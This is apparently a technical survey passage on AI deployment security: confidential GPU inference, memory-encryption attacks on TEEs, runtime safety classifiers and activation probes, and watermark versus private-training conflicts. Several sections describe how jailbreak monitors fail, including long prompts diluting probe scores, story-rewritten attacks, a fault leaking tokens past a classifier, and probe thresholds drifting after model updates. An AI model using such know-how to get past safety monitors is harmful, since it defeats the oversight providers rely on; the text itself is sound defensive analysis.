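*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measures how much hardware protection slows language models on a rented cloud machine. Wang, Waqas and Smith work for Anonym, which is part of Mozilla and does not make the hardware. With protection on, the total output of Mistral-7B fell 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and that of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B fell 17%, from 994 to 820. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure. The wait for the first token rose by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen.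 Qwen also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests, so an operator who tested only a lightly loaded server might buy too few machines.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report performance losses of only 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but 30% to 40% with standard serving software. Their employer, Confidential.ai, appears to sell this kind of protection. They trace much of the difference to how the software sends work to the graphics processor. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection, and generating one token can require nearly 200 instructions. In a synthetic test, protection made each step 2.4 times slower, but only 4% slower when the software bundled the instructions. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how the serving software sends instructions. Protection did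 not increase energy use.

The B200 results also weaken an argument for TEESlice. In 2024, Li and colleagues wrote that protected graphics processors could not be used for models spread over several of them. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion weights on eight B200s with a slowdown of about 3%, although training on eight was 10% to 13% slower.

Neither benchmark tested whether the protection works. Encrypting the memory also does not hide the timing leaks that come from the serving software.

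### Attacks on the protection itself

In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to how current TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who watches the memory can tell when a value repeats. TEE.fail extracts secrets from these repetitions, while Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same place in memory.

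These attacks can defeat attestation as well as secrecy. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the TEE.fail attack obtained a key that Intel's TDX uses to certify machines. With such a key, an attacker could presumably make an unprotected machine look genuine. The paper also describes its own software-only attack, which extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips.

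A counter that changes with every write would stop the same data from producing the same encrypted text. Intel's older SGX for consumer PCs varied its encryption this way and resisted this kind of attack, but adding counters to current chips would require new hardware. Counters also use memory bandwidth, which neural networks need.

The physical attacks matter less in a guarded data centre, where few people can open a server. But AMD's design assumes that whoever hosts the machine won't attack it physically, even though it treats the host's software as hostile. A customer who rents a protected graphics processor therefore still has to trust the cloud company's staff and physical security.

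### Where partitioning is still useful

There is now little reason to partition language models in data centres. Running the whole model in protected hardware makes it at most about a fifth slower with well-chosen settings. It also protects users' prompts as well as the weights, and nobody has to work out which parts are safe to expose.

Running a whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is harder on phones, cars and ordinary PCs than on data-centre GPUs. In June 2024, an H100, a data-centre GPU with a TEE, cost about 15 times as much as a high-end consumer graphics card, which had none. *Amulet* (2025) names limited protected memory as the main bottleneck for running whole models in the TEEs of edge devices. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, gives the same reason for running only part of a model in the TEE. The survey reports that one recent scheme, TensorShield,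 comes close to full protection and runs up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE methods. TensorShield first needs 23 to 85 minutes of measurements on the device's hardware.

Better memory encryption could eventually make full protection practical on these devices too. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that encrypting all of a graphics processor's memory traffic roughly halved its speed, because the encryption circuits could not keep up. The paper's own design loses only 5% to 7% of the speed, partly because it leaves the least important weights unencrypted. But this split between encrypted and unencrypted weights is another partition chosen after training, so it would need testing against an attacker who starts from a public model.

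The owner of a phone or car also has physical access to it and can take as long as they like to attack it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the TEE is secure, and Li and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks. The 2025 attacks relied on removable server memory, so they do not directly apply to phones. But if someone breaks into a phone's TEE, TEESlice protects no better than hiding the whole model, because everything private is inside the TEE.

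TEESlice also needs a public model that is already close to what the company wants. If a company trained its whole model on private data, no part of it is safe to run outside the TEE. If that model is too large or too slow to run entirely inside the TEE, the company can keep it on a server, or ship it and accept that some users will be able to copy it.

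## Runtime safety classifiers that reuse the model's own computation

A company that keeps its model on a server can run a classifier, usually a smaller model, that reads the user's requests and the main model's answers as they are produced and stops any reply that looks dangerous. The classifier is part of the serving software, so the company can change it without retraining the main model. But it uses the same processors as the main model, and each false alarm denies a user an answer. Anthropic reduced both problems between its first and second generations of classifiers, partly by reusing numbers that the main model had already calculated.

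### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Other models then translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them as known types of jailbreak. To cover a new threat, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

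Two classifiers learn from these examples. One reads the prompt, and the other estimates after every token of the answer whether the full answer will be harmful. This lets the server stream the answer to users and still stop it partway through.

Paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours searching the prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. None found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too strict for real use. Sharma and colleagues then added many more harmless categories, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The new version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation.

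The refusal figure represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The paid testers attacked the strict prototype, whereas the tests of the practical version were automated.

One report from the testers looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a software fault let the server send up to 128 more tokens afterward. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

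### Reading the question and answer together

An answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful as a reply to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It needs 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model reads every answer.

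To reduce this, they built a cascade. A classifier about a third the size screens every exchange and passes roughly 10% to the larger one. The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier, but a more efficient version of the large classifier accounts for a factor of three. Compared with running the larger classifier on all traffic, the cascade needs about 1/3 + 0.1 = 43% of the computation. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the cascade could not save much more unless its first stage used far less computation.

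### A probe on the model's activations

A linear probe reads activations, the intermediate values that the main model calculates for each token. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t=w\cdot a_t+b,\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe needs little computation because the main model has already processed the text. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on activations from every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

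Training such a probe is harder than the formula suggests. Each training label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Many harmful exchanges begin with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly letting that text through. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss ℓ at each position by the exponential of the averaged score:

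$$\text{loss}=\sum_t \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u}}\;\ell(y,\bar z_t).$$

Positions that look harmless then get little weight. In a harmless exchange, the most confident false alarm gets the most weight. This is appropriate because a single alarm ends the reply. The averaging prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm.

### An invented cascade

Suppose a probe adds 1% to the model's computation and runs on all traffic. It flags 5% of exchanges, and a classifier that costs 50% of the model's computation examines those. If c₁ and c₂ are the two costs and f is the share flagged, the average added computation is

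$$c_1+f\,c_2=1\%+0.05\times 50\%=3.5\%.$$

Running the classifier on every message would add 50% to the model's computation. Running it only on suspicious-looking messages adds less under ordinary traffic, but someone who sends only such messages can raise the added computation to 51% for each one. Other computation that varies with the input can be exploited in the same way.

### The two generations compared

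In Anthropic's final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

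| System | Computation, relative to the earlier pair | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% in the last row is a share of the earlier classifiers' computation, not the model's, so its match with the invented example is a coincidence. If those two classifiers still added 23.7% to the model's computation, as in 2025, the new system would add about 0.8%.

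The fall in computation is large enough to be convincing. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the earlier pair's rate, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also changed, with four of the eight questions new for the last two systems, and the systems guarded different models.

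The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured 0.073% for the earlier generation themselves. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones. A designer who cared only about wrongful refusals would choose the cascade without the probe, which takes eight times as much computation.

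### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a language model in a different kind of cascade. The system allows prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. This saves computation on obvious attacks, but a false alarm with a very high score is final, whereas in Anthropic's system the second classifier can still correct false alarms from the first.

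One such cascade had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues warn that the uncertainty ranges overlap for most of the settings they compared, so the ranking is tentative.

The clearest finding is that long prompts can make a probe fail. Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, then tested on very long ones, typically containing hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code.

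| How the probe combines its scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted towards relevant tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a few harmful tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 5 and 9,900 harmless ones each score −1, the average is −0.94, and the prompt looks safe. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a longer prompt has more chances to contain a harmless token with a high score. Averaging over a short window is a compromise. Training on long prompts also worked, with the classifier missing 1.3% of attacks, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

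The team that sets the service's maximum prompt length may not know how the probe combines its scores. Raising the limit could disable a probe that had passed all its tests on short prompts.

Google has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

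### When the model changes

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, whereas a separate classifier takes text as input and can work with any model. After the model is updated, the same sentence may produce different activations, and the probe's weights may no longer fit them.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, changed the models and tested the same probes again. Each probe was scored by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Quantisation, which can weaken the refusals a model learned in safety training, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests and made no probe unusable. Fine-tuning caused drops at least that large in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and left nearly 14% of the probes with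 an AUC below 0.70.

The updated models usually still contained the information, and new probes trained on them typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. It runs the same prompts through both models and learns a transformation from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC.

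Routine variation in the serving software seems to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that probes reading a fixed prompt can be trained at one batch size and numerical precision and used at another.

A probe with a good AUC can still fail in deployment, because AUC measures only the order of the scores and a deployed probe also needs a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the probe now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

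Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updates to publicly released models shifted the error rates of frozen probes. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it fixed afterward. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another case, the probe raised far fewer false alarms, but its detection of harmful prompts fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC changed by at most 0.006 across the 18 main comparisons.

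False alarms at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, most of which were between a raw model and the chat model made from it. In the other nine, mostly updates to existing chat models, false alarms doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. A company that replaces one chat model with the next can probably expect results closer to those of the second group, although the two groups also differed in how the models received their prompts.

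Duan saw many large drops in AUC, but Shire and Kim saw none. This may be partly because Duan tested probes at six fixed depths in each network, while Shire and Kim's main results use the depth that worked best before the update. Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, whereas Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. Some of Duan's fine-tuning also deliberately changed how the model handled private information, and the probes for private information had the largest drops.

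In a cascade, a shifted threshold also changes the amount of computation. Shire and Kim repeated their tests with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, and the largest increase in the flagged share was about fivefold. In the invented cascade, that would raise the flagged share from 5% to about 26% and the added computation from 3.5% to 14%. A shift that lowers the flagged share is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. The classifier receives less traffic, computation falls and users complain less, but more attacks get through.

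Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new cut-off. This brought false alarms back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in all nine comparisons in the first group. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee that the probe still catches attacks, so the company also needs a set of labelled harmful prompts to test detection. These checks have to become part of every model release, and the model team can no longer ship an update without involving the team responsible for the probe.

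### Whether stacked defences multiply

Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same inputs.

Most real pairs probably fall in between. If each filter misses a share m of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

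$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

With m = 10% and a correlation of only 0.3, the filters together miss 3.7%, nearly four times as many as independent filters would.

Two filters that each wrongly refuse 0.5% of harmless requests will together refuse up to 1% if either can block an exchange. Requiring both to flag an exchange before blocking it reduces wrongful refusals but increases misses. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges would then miss 19%. A strict cascade blocks only what both stages flag, so its first stage has to flag far more than the system will finally refuse. In Anthropic's final system, the probe escalated about 110 exchanges for each one refused.

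Sharma and colleagues measured how much each defence contributed in their prototype, using a sample of prompts from the paid testers.

| Defences in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Few of the prompts worked even without defences, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The prompt classifier stopped about six in seven of the remainder, and the answer classifier then stopped three in four of what was left. Stacking the defences clearly helped, but these results cannot establish that the failures were independent. That would require knowing what share of attacks the answer classifier stops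 without the prompt classifier. If the share is still three in four, the miss rates multiply, but if it is higher, the two classifiers tend to miss the same attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe, which takes little compute, with one separate classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data.

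Google's results also suggest that probes and language models have different weaknesses. On a set of known jailbreaks, the chosen probe missed 2.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. On the attacks rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. But these separate miss rates do not show how many attacks both missed.

Any measured correlation also depends on the attacks in the test. An attacker who knows about both filters will look for inputs that pass both, and such inputs can exist even if failures on an ordinary test set are independent. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this for neural networks by testing two defences whose parts were designed to work together and a third that combined three unrelated defences. Adaptive attacks defeated all three with only small changes to the inputs. Expert testers have also defeated layered safeguards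 on language models, including Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers, though with substantial effort.

Even independent filters mainly delay an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The delay gives the provider time to notice repeated refusals and suspend the account, which is a further defence in the serving software.

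Reusing the model's computation also creates a shared weakness that two separate text classifiers would not have. The model's refusals and the probe depend on the same weights, so one round of fine-tuning can weaken both. Tests on a single version of the model cannot reveal this. After each update, the company needs to measure how many attacks get past both, because the combined miss rate may equal the product of the two individual miss rates before an update but not after it.

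## Watermarks, private training and adversarial training in one classifier

A model update can weaken a safety probe and the model's refusals at the same time, but some defences already conflict during training. Szyller and Asokan looked for such conflicts by training more than 1,000 image classifiers. They paired three ways of proving ownership with two training defences, and three of the six pairs conflicted.

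### Three ways to prove ownership

A company that finds a suspiciously similar model on a rival's server needs evidence that it is a copy. One option is a backdoor watermark, which the company plants in its own model during training. It picks trigger images that have nothing to do with the task, gives them random labels and trains the model to memorise them. The triggers were 100 pictures of clothing for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), and pictures of traffic signs for CIFAR-10.

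To check a suspect model, the company sends it the triggers. An unrelated model can match the random labels only by luck. With n triggers and m classes, the chance that it gets at most k of them wrong is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i}.$$

For 100 triggers, ten classes and three mistakes, this is about 10⁻⁹².

Radioactive data marks a dataset, so that its owner can recognise models trained on it. The owner makes invisible changes to some of the images (10% in these experiments), using a search much like the one for adversarial examples. The changes push all the marked images in a few chosen directions. A model trained on them should then fit the marked version x + φ of an image slightly better than the original x. The owner averages the difference in loss over the N marked images,

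$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\big[\ell(f(x),y)-\ell(f(x+\varphi),y)\big],$$

and treats a clearly positive result as evidence.

Dataset inference is a test for stolen models that requires no change to the data or the model. It measures how far images are from the points where the model would change its answer. These distances tend to differ between images the model trained on and images it has never seen, and the owner trains a second, small model to recognise the difference. If a suspect model shows the same pattern on the owner's private training data, a statistical test flags it as stolen.

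### How private training limits each example

One of the two training defences is adversarial training. The other is private training with DP-SGD. At every step, the procedure calculates a separate gradient g for each of the B examples in a batch. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds random noise z and averages:

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\sigma C z\right).$$

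Training then updates the model's weights using g̃. A larger σ adds more noise and lowers the privacy budget ε. Szyller and Asokan set C to 1 and ε to 3.

Suppose an ordinary image has a gradient of length 0.5, and a trigger with a random label has one of length 20 because it is so hard to fit. Without clipping, the trigger has 40 times as much influence on the update. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 1 reduces that to twice as much, and the noise may hide most of what remains.

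### What the pairs did to each other

Szyller and Asokan compared each pair of protections with each protection used alone. They declared a conflict if ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points, or if watermark accuracy (the share of triggers that get the planted label) fell by more than 30. A loss difference below 0.01 for radioactive data or a p-value above 0.001 for dataset inference also counted as a conflict. They repeated the training ten times for each pair and averaged the results.

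| Method and measure | Dataset | Alone | With private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark accuracy | MNIST | 97% | 36% | 99% |
| | FashionMNIST | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 97% |
| Radioactive data, difference in loss | MNIST | 0.284 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| | FashionMNIST | 0.191 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.202 | 0.190 | 0.003 |

Private training damaged the watermark on all three datasets. The triggers have random labels, so the model has to memorise each one, and private training limits this memorisation. Radioactive data survived because thousands of marked images push the model in the same few directions, so no single image needs much influence.

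Adversarial training left the watermark intact, but the watermark made adversarial training less effective. Robust accuracy fell from 69% to 51% on FashionMNIST and from 82% to 65% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it fell from 95% to 88%, which is within the threshold. This surprised Szyller and Asokan, because they had chosen triggers unlike the training images. They suggest that the network still represents triggers and training images similarly, so the triggers' random labels create nearby wrong answers for an attacker to find. Duddu and colleagues later wrongly summarised this result as adversarial training suppressing the watermark.

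With radioactive data, by contrast, robust accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its normal level, but the mark disappeared. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore small changes to an image, such as the radioactive mark.

Dataset inference still worked alongside both defences, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰, but it can also flag a model that was not stolen. Szyller and Asokan split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves and trained a model on each. The test wrongly flagged the second model as stolen from the first, with a p-value of 10⁻¹². It may therefore partly detect that two datasets are alike, which would also help to explain why neither defence affected it. A company could rely on the test only if nobody else had similar data, which is hard to guarantee because two companies may buy data from the same supplier.

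Some fingerprints of this kind are less durable. Duddu and colleagues cite a method that identifies a model by its response to specially made adversarial examples, and adversarial training defeats it.

If one company collects the data, trains the model and runs it, it can drop the protection it needs least. That is harder when different companies do these jobs. A data supplier might sell radioactive images to a company that uses adversarial training, and neither would notice that the training had removed the mark until the supplier checked for it. Szyller and Asokan conclude that suppliers need to say in advance which training methods would disable their protections.

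### Whether a weak watermark is still evidence

The 30-point threshold for watermarks is stricter than it needs to be to identify an exact copy. By the formula for lucky matches, the chance that an unrelated model matches at least 36 of 100 triggers is about 3 in a trillion, and the chance that it matches at least 30 is about 1 in 40 million. The damaged watermarks on MNIST and FashionMNIST would therefore still identify an exact copy. The CIFAR-10 watermark was gone, because an unrelated model would match 12 or more triggers about 30% of the time.

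A weak watermark leaves less margin, though, because a thief who trains the model further or trains a copy on its answers will usually weaken the watermark more, and 30% may then fall to chance.

The formal privacy guarantee also allows more memorisation than the experiments found. Let p be the probability that the trained model gives a particular trigger its random label. Without that trigger in the training data, the model would miss the label with probability 0.9. Applying the definition of differential privacy to such a miss, and ignoring the tiny δ, gives

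$$0.9\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le 1-0.9\,e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 3, watermark accuracy could in principle reach 95.5%. The losses in the table therefore come from how DP-SGD works in practice, and a better private procedure might avoid some of them. The guarantee is much stricter at ε = 1. A model trained without the trigger would match its label with probability 0.1, so the definition of differential privacy gives p ≤ 0.1e, or about 27%. Any procedure that treats each trigger as a private record would lose about 70 points of watermark accuracy.

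### Attempts at repair

Szyller and Asokan first tried weaker settings. Raising the privacy budget improved watermark accuracy, but accuracy stayed below 50% at every value. Using more triggers also helped but did not resolve the conflict. With adversarial training, lowering the limit on attack size resolved the conflict on FashionMNIST but left the model with little protection against larger attacks.

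Cutting the number of triggers from 100 to 25 made adversarial training more effective. It also raised the chance of a false match on CIFAR-10 from 10⁻⁹² to 10⁻¹⁸, which is still too small to be much of a practical concern. But the conflict remained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. For radioactive data, marking 20% or 35% of the images instead of 10% lowered ordinary accuracy and did not make the mark any easier to detect.

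They then exempted the ownership marks from the training defence. For example, the model learned ordinary images through DP-SGD and triggers through normal training.

| Pair | Measure | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and private training | Watermark accuracy before | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| | Watermark accuracy after | 97% | 99% | 67% |
| Watermark and adversarial training | Robust accuracy before | 88% | 51% | 65% |
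| | Robust accuracy after | 89% | 51% | 69% |

The exemption worked for private training because clipping and noise had kept the model from learning the triggers. In adversarial training, the model learned the triggers even without an exemption, and learning them caused the damage, so an exemption could not help much. Radioactive data did not recover either, with loss differences of 0.004 or less.

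With this exemption, the model may no longer be private, because DP-SGD's guarantee assumes that every update is clipped and noisy, and the trigger updates are neither. Szyller and Asokan do not settle the question, but they point out that researchers often train a model on public data without privacy before training it privately on sensitive data, and that the triggers may not matter for privacy.

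The people in the private dataset should keep their protection, because an update on the triggers uses only the triggers and the current weights. Further computation on the output of a private procedure cannot reveal more about the private records unless it uses those records again. The guarantee does not cover the triggers themselves. This reasoning would fail if the company chose its triggers by looking at the private data, or if the software mixed statistics from the trigger images and the private images.

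### How much weight the results can bear

The private CIFAR-10 model classified only 38% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 92% for the unprotected one. Few companies would deploy such an inaccurate model, so the loss of its watermark is weak evidence about models they would deploy. Szyller and Asokan used this network because it could support all three ownership methods. They mention that training a small classifier on preprocessed images is a more accurate private method, but they expect such a classifier to lack the capacity for a watermark.

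All the networks were small. Szyller and Asokan doubt that larger ones would remove the conflicts, since theirs already fitted the training data well, but they did not test this.

A robust accuracy of 82% on CIFAR-10 is also surprisingly high. In the compression experiments, uncompressed networks with adversarial training scored about 50% when the attacker could change each pixel by 8 out of 255, and here the limit was larger, at 10. The attack may have been weak, or the limit may have been defined differently. A stronger attack could change both the starting accuracy and the size of the conflict.

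The finding that ordinary accuracy never suffered depends on a late change to the statistical test. For models with both a watermark and adversarial training, the test could not confirm that accuracy fell by less than 10 points on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10, so Szyller and Asokan accepted a limit of 11 points, which it could confirm. An application that can't tolerate a 10-point loss would need a stricter test.

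### A watermark made of adversarial examples

In *Elevating Defenses*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2023) kept adversarial training and changed the watermark. Their triggers are training images, rather than unrelated pictures, with larger adversarial changes than those used in adversarial training. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, adversarial training used changes of up to 0.25 and the triggers used changes of up to 0.4. An adversarially trained model without the watermark correctly classified only 0.1% of images with changes that large, so the owner can recognise a model that has learned the triggers.

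| Training | MNIST robust accuracy | FashionMNIST robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 92.8% | 71.0% |
| With unrelated pictures as triggers | 88.4% | 57.8% |
| With adversarial triggers | 92.0% | 65.8% |

The new triggers removed most of the damage, and the model still recognised 100% of them on MNIST and 93% on FashionMNIST. Under Szyller and Asokan's thresholds, this pair no longer conflicts. The two projects used similar small networks, and Thakkar and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10.

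The adversarial triggers were also easier to detect in models copied through their answers, which recognised 54% to 68% of them but only 5% to 9% of the unrelated pictures. Thakkar and colleagues treat anything above 50% as proof of copying, but that threshold needs more support. The 0.1% figure is for changes designed to fool the model under test. A rival's independently trained model might classify many of the same images correctly, particularly if its own adversarial training allowed larger changes. The owner would need to test a range of independently trained models before accusing anyone of copying.

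A thief who has the model can try to remove the watermark. After 90% of its weights were pruned, the FashionMNIST model recognised only about 30% of the adversarial triggers, but a larger share of the unrelated pictures. Adversarial training may make watermarks easier to remove in general. *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (2023) reports one comparison in which further training reduced watermark accuracy to 57% in an ordinary model and to 21% in an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model kept less of its watermark under four of the six removal methods and more under the other two. The watermarks described as intact in the earlier experiments were measured before any attempt to remove them.

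### Private training in a language model

Private training has since scaled well beyond those small classifiers. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) describes Google's model of the same name as the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. The model has 1 billion weights and a privacy budget of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They found no matches, even approximate ones, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text. Private training reduced the model's abilities. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, VaultGemma scored 39.1 and the non-private Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0. On trivia questions, they scored 11.2 and 39.8. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so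 privacy may not explain the whole gap.

Sinha and colleagues did not test an ownership watermark, but the conflict with private training should be sharper in a language model. A classifier with ten classes gives the right label one time in ten by luck. A language model's owner could instead teach it a secret reply that an unrelated model would produce only once in a billion tries. If that reply appeared in a single training sequence, the guarantee would limit the chance of the model learning it to

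$$e^{2}\times10^{-9}+1.1\times10^{-10}\approx 7.5\times10^{-9}.$$

The formal guarantee alone therefore rules out this watermark, which it did not do for the image classifiers at ε = 3.

The owner could get around this by repeating the secret. The guarantee covers each sequence separately, and every extra copy raises the limit by a factor of about seven, so with 11 copies it no longer rules anything out. In practice the owner would probably need more. VaultGemma was trained with 100,000 updates of about 518,000 sequences each, so it saw each sequence about four times. Those four uses can push the model by at most 4C in one direction, while the noise from all the updates adds up to about 194C in the same direction, so matching the noise would take roughly 50 copies. This estimate is crude because gradients change direction as the model learns, but even 5,000 copies would be a negligible share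 of 13 trillion tokens.

A repeated watermark could therefore probably coexist with private training, because repetition weakens the privacy guarantee. The guarantee is also weaker for personal details that appear on hundreds of web pages. Some documents entered VaultGemma's training data up to seven times. For a short document that appears seven times, the effective privacy budget is 14 rather than 2, and e^14 is about 1.2 million.

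### What private training does to size and precision

Private training also affects how large a model should be. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with up to 778 million weights at many noise levels and used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of computation. With 10²² operations, the best private model should have about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The rest of the computation goes into larger batches and more updates. Larger batches help because the procedure adds noise once per batch, so each example's share of the noise shrinks.

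McKenna and colleagues found that, with data from 100 million people and a privacy budget of 1, using more than about 10²⁰ operations brought little benefit unless the developer also collected more data or accepted weaker privacy. Their experiments used an older type of language model, but a revised version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

A smaller model uses less energy and answers faster, so here the privacy defence also helps a deployed system stay within its energy and response-time limits. But adversarial training works best in large networks, so a developer who wanted both defences would have to choose a size that suits one of them badly, even if the two training procedures did not otherwise interfere.

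Low-precision arithmetic is an obvious way to offset the extra computation, but it also conflicts with private training. In *DPQuant*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a traffic-sign classifier with 4-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell by about 1% with ordinary training and by up to 5% with private training. In their worst case, the loss with private training was 40%. Earlier work had found little loss at 16 bits.

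They trace the problem to the noise that private training adds to the clipped gradient. In their example, the gradient's entries were on average 32 times smaller than the noise. The noisy updates moved the weights erratically, which made the next gradients about twice as large as in ordinary training. A 4-bit format must spread its few values over a range that includes the largest entry, so when the gradients double, the rounding errors double too and their variance quadruples.

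Their remedy rounds only some rows of units at a time and changes the selection after each pass through the data, favouring rows where rounding does the least harm. Gao and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.21 times with less than 2% loss of accuracy. The speedup is a theoretical figure for low-precision hardware, and the results are for image classifiers, so a team training a language model would have to measure speed and accuracy again.

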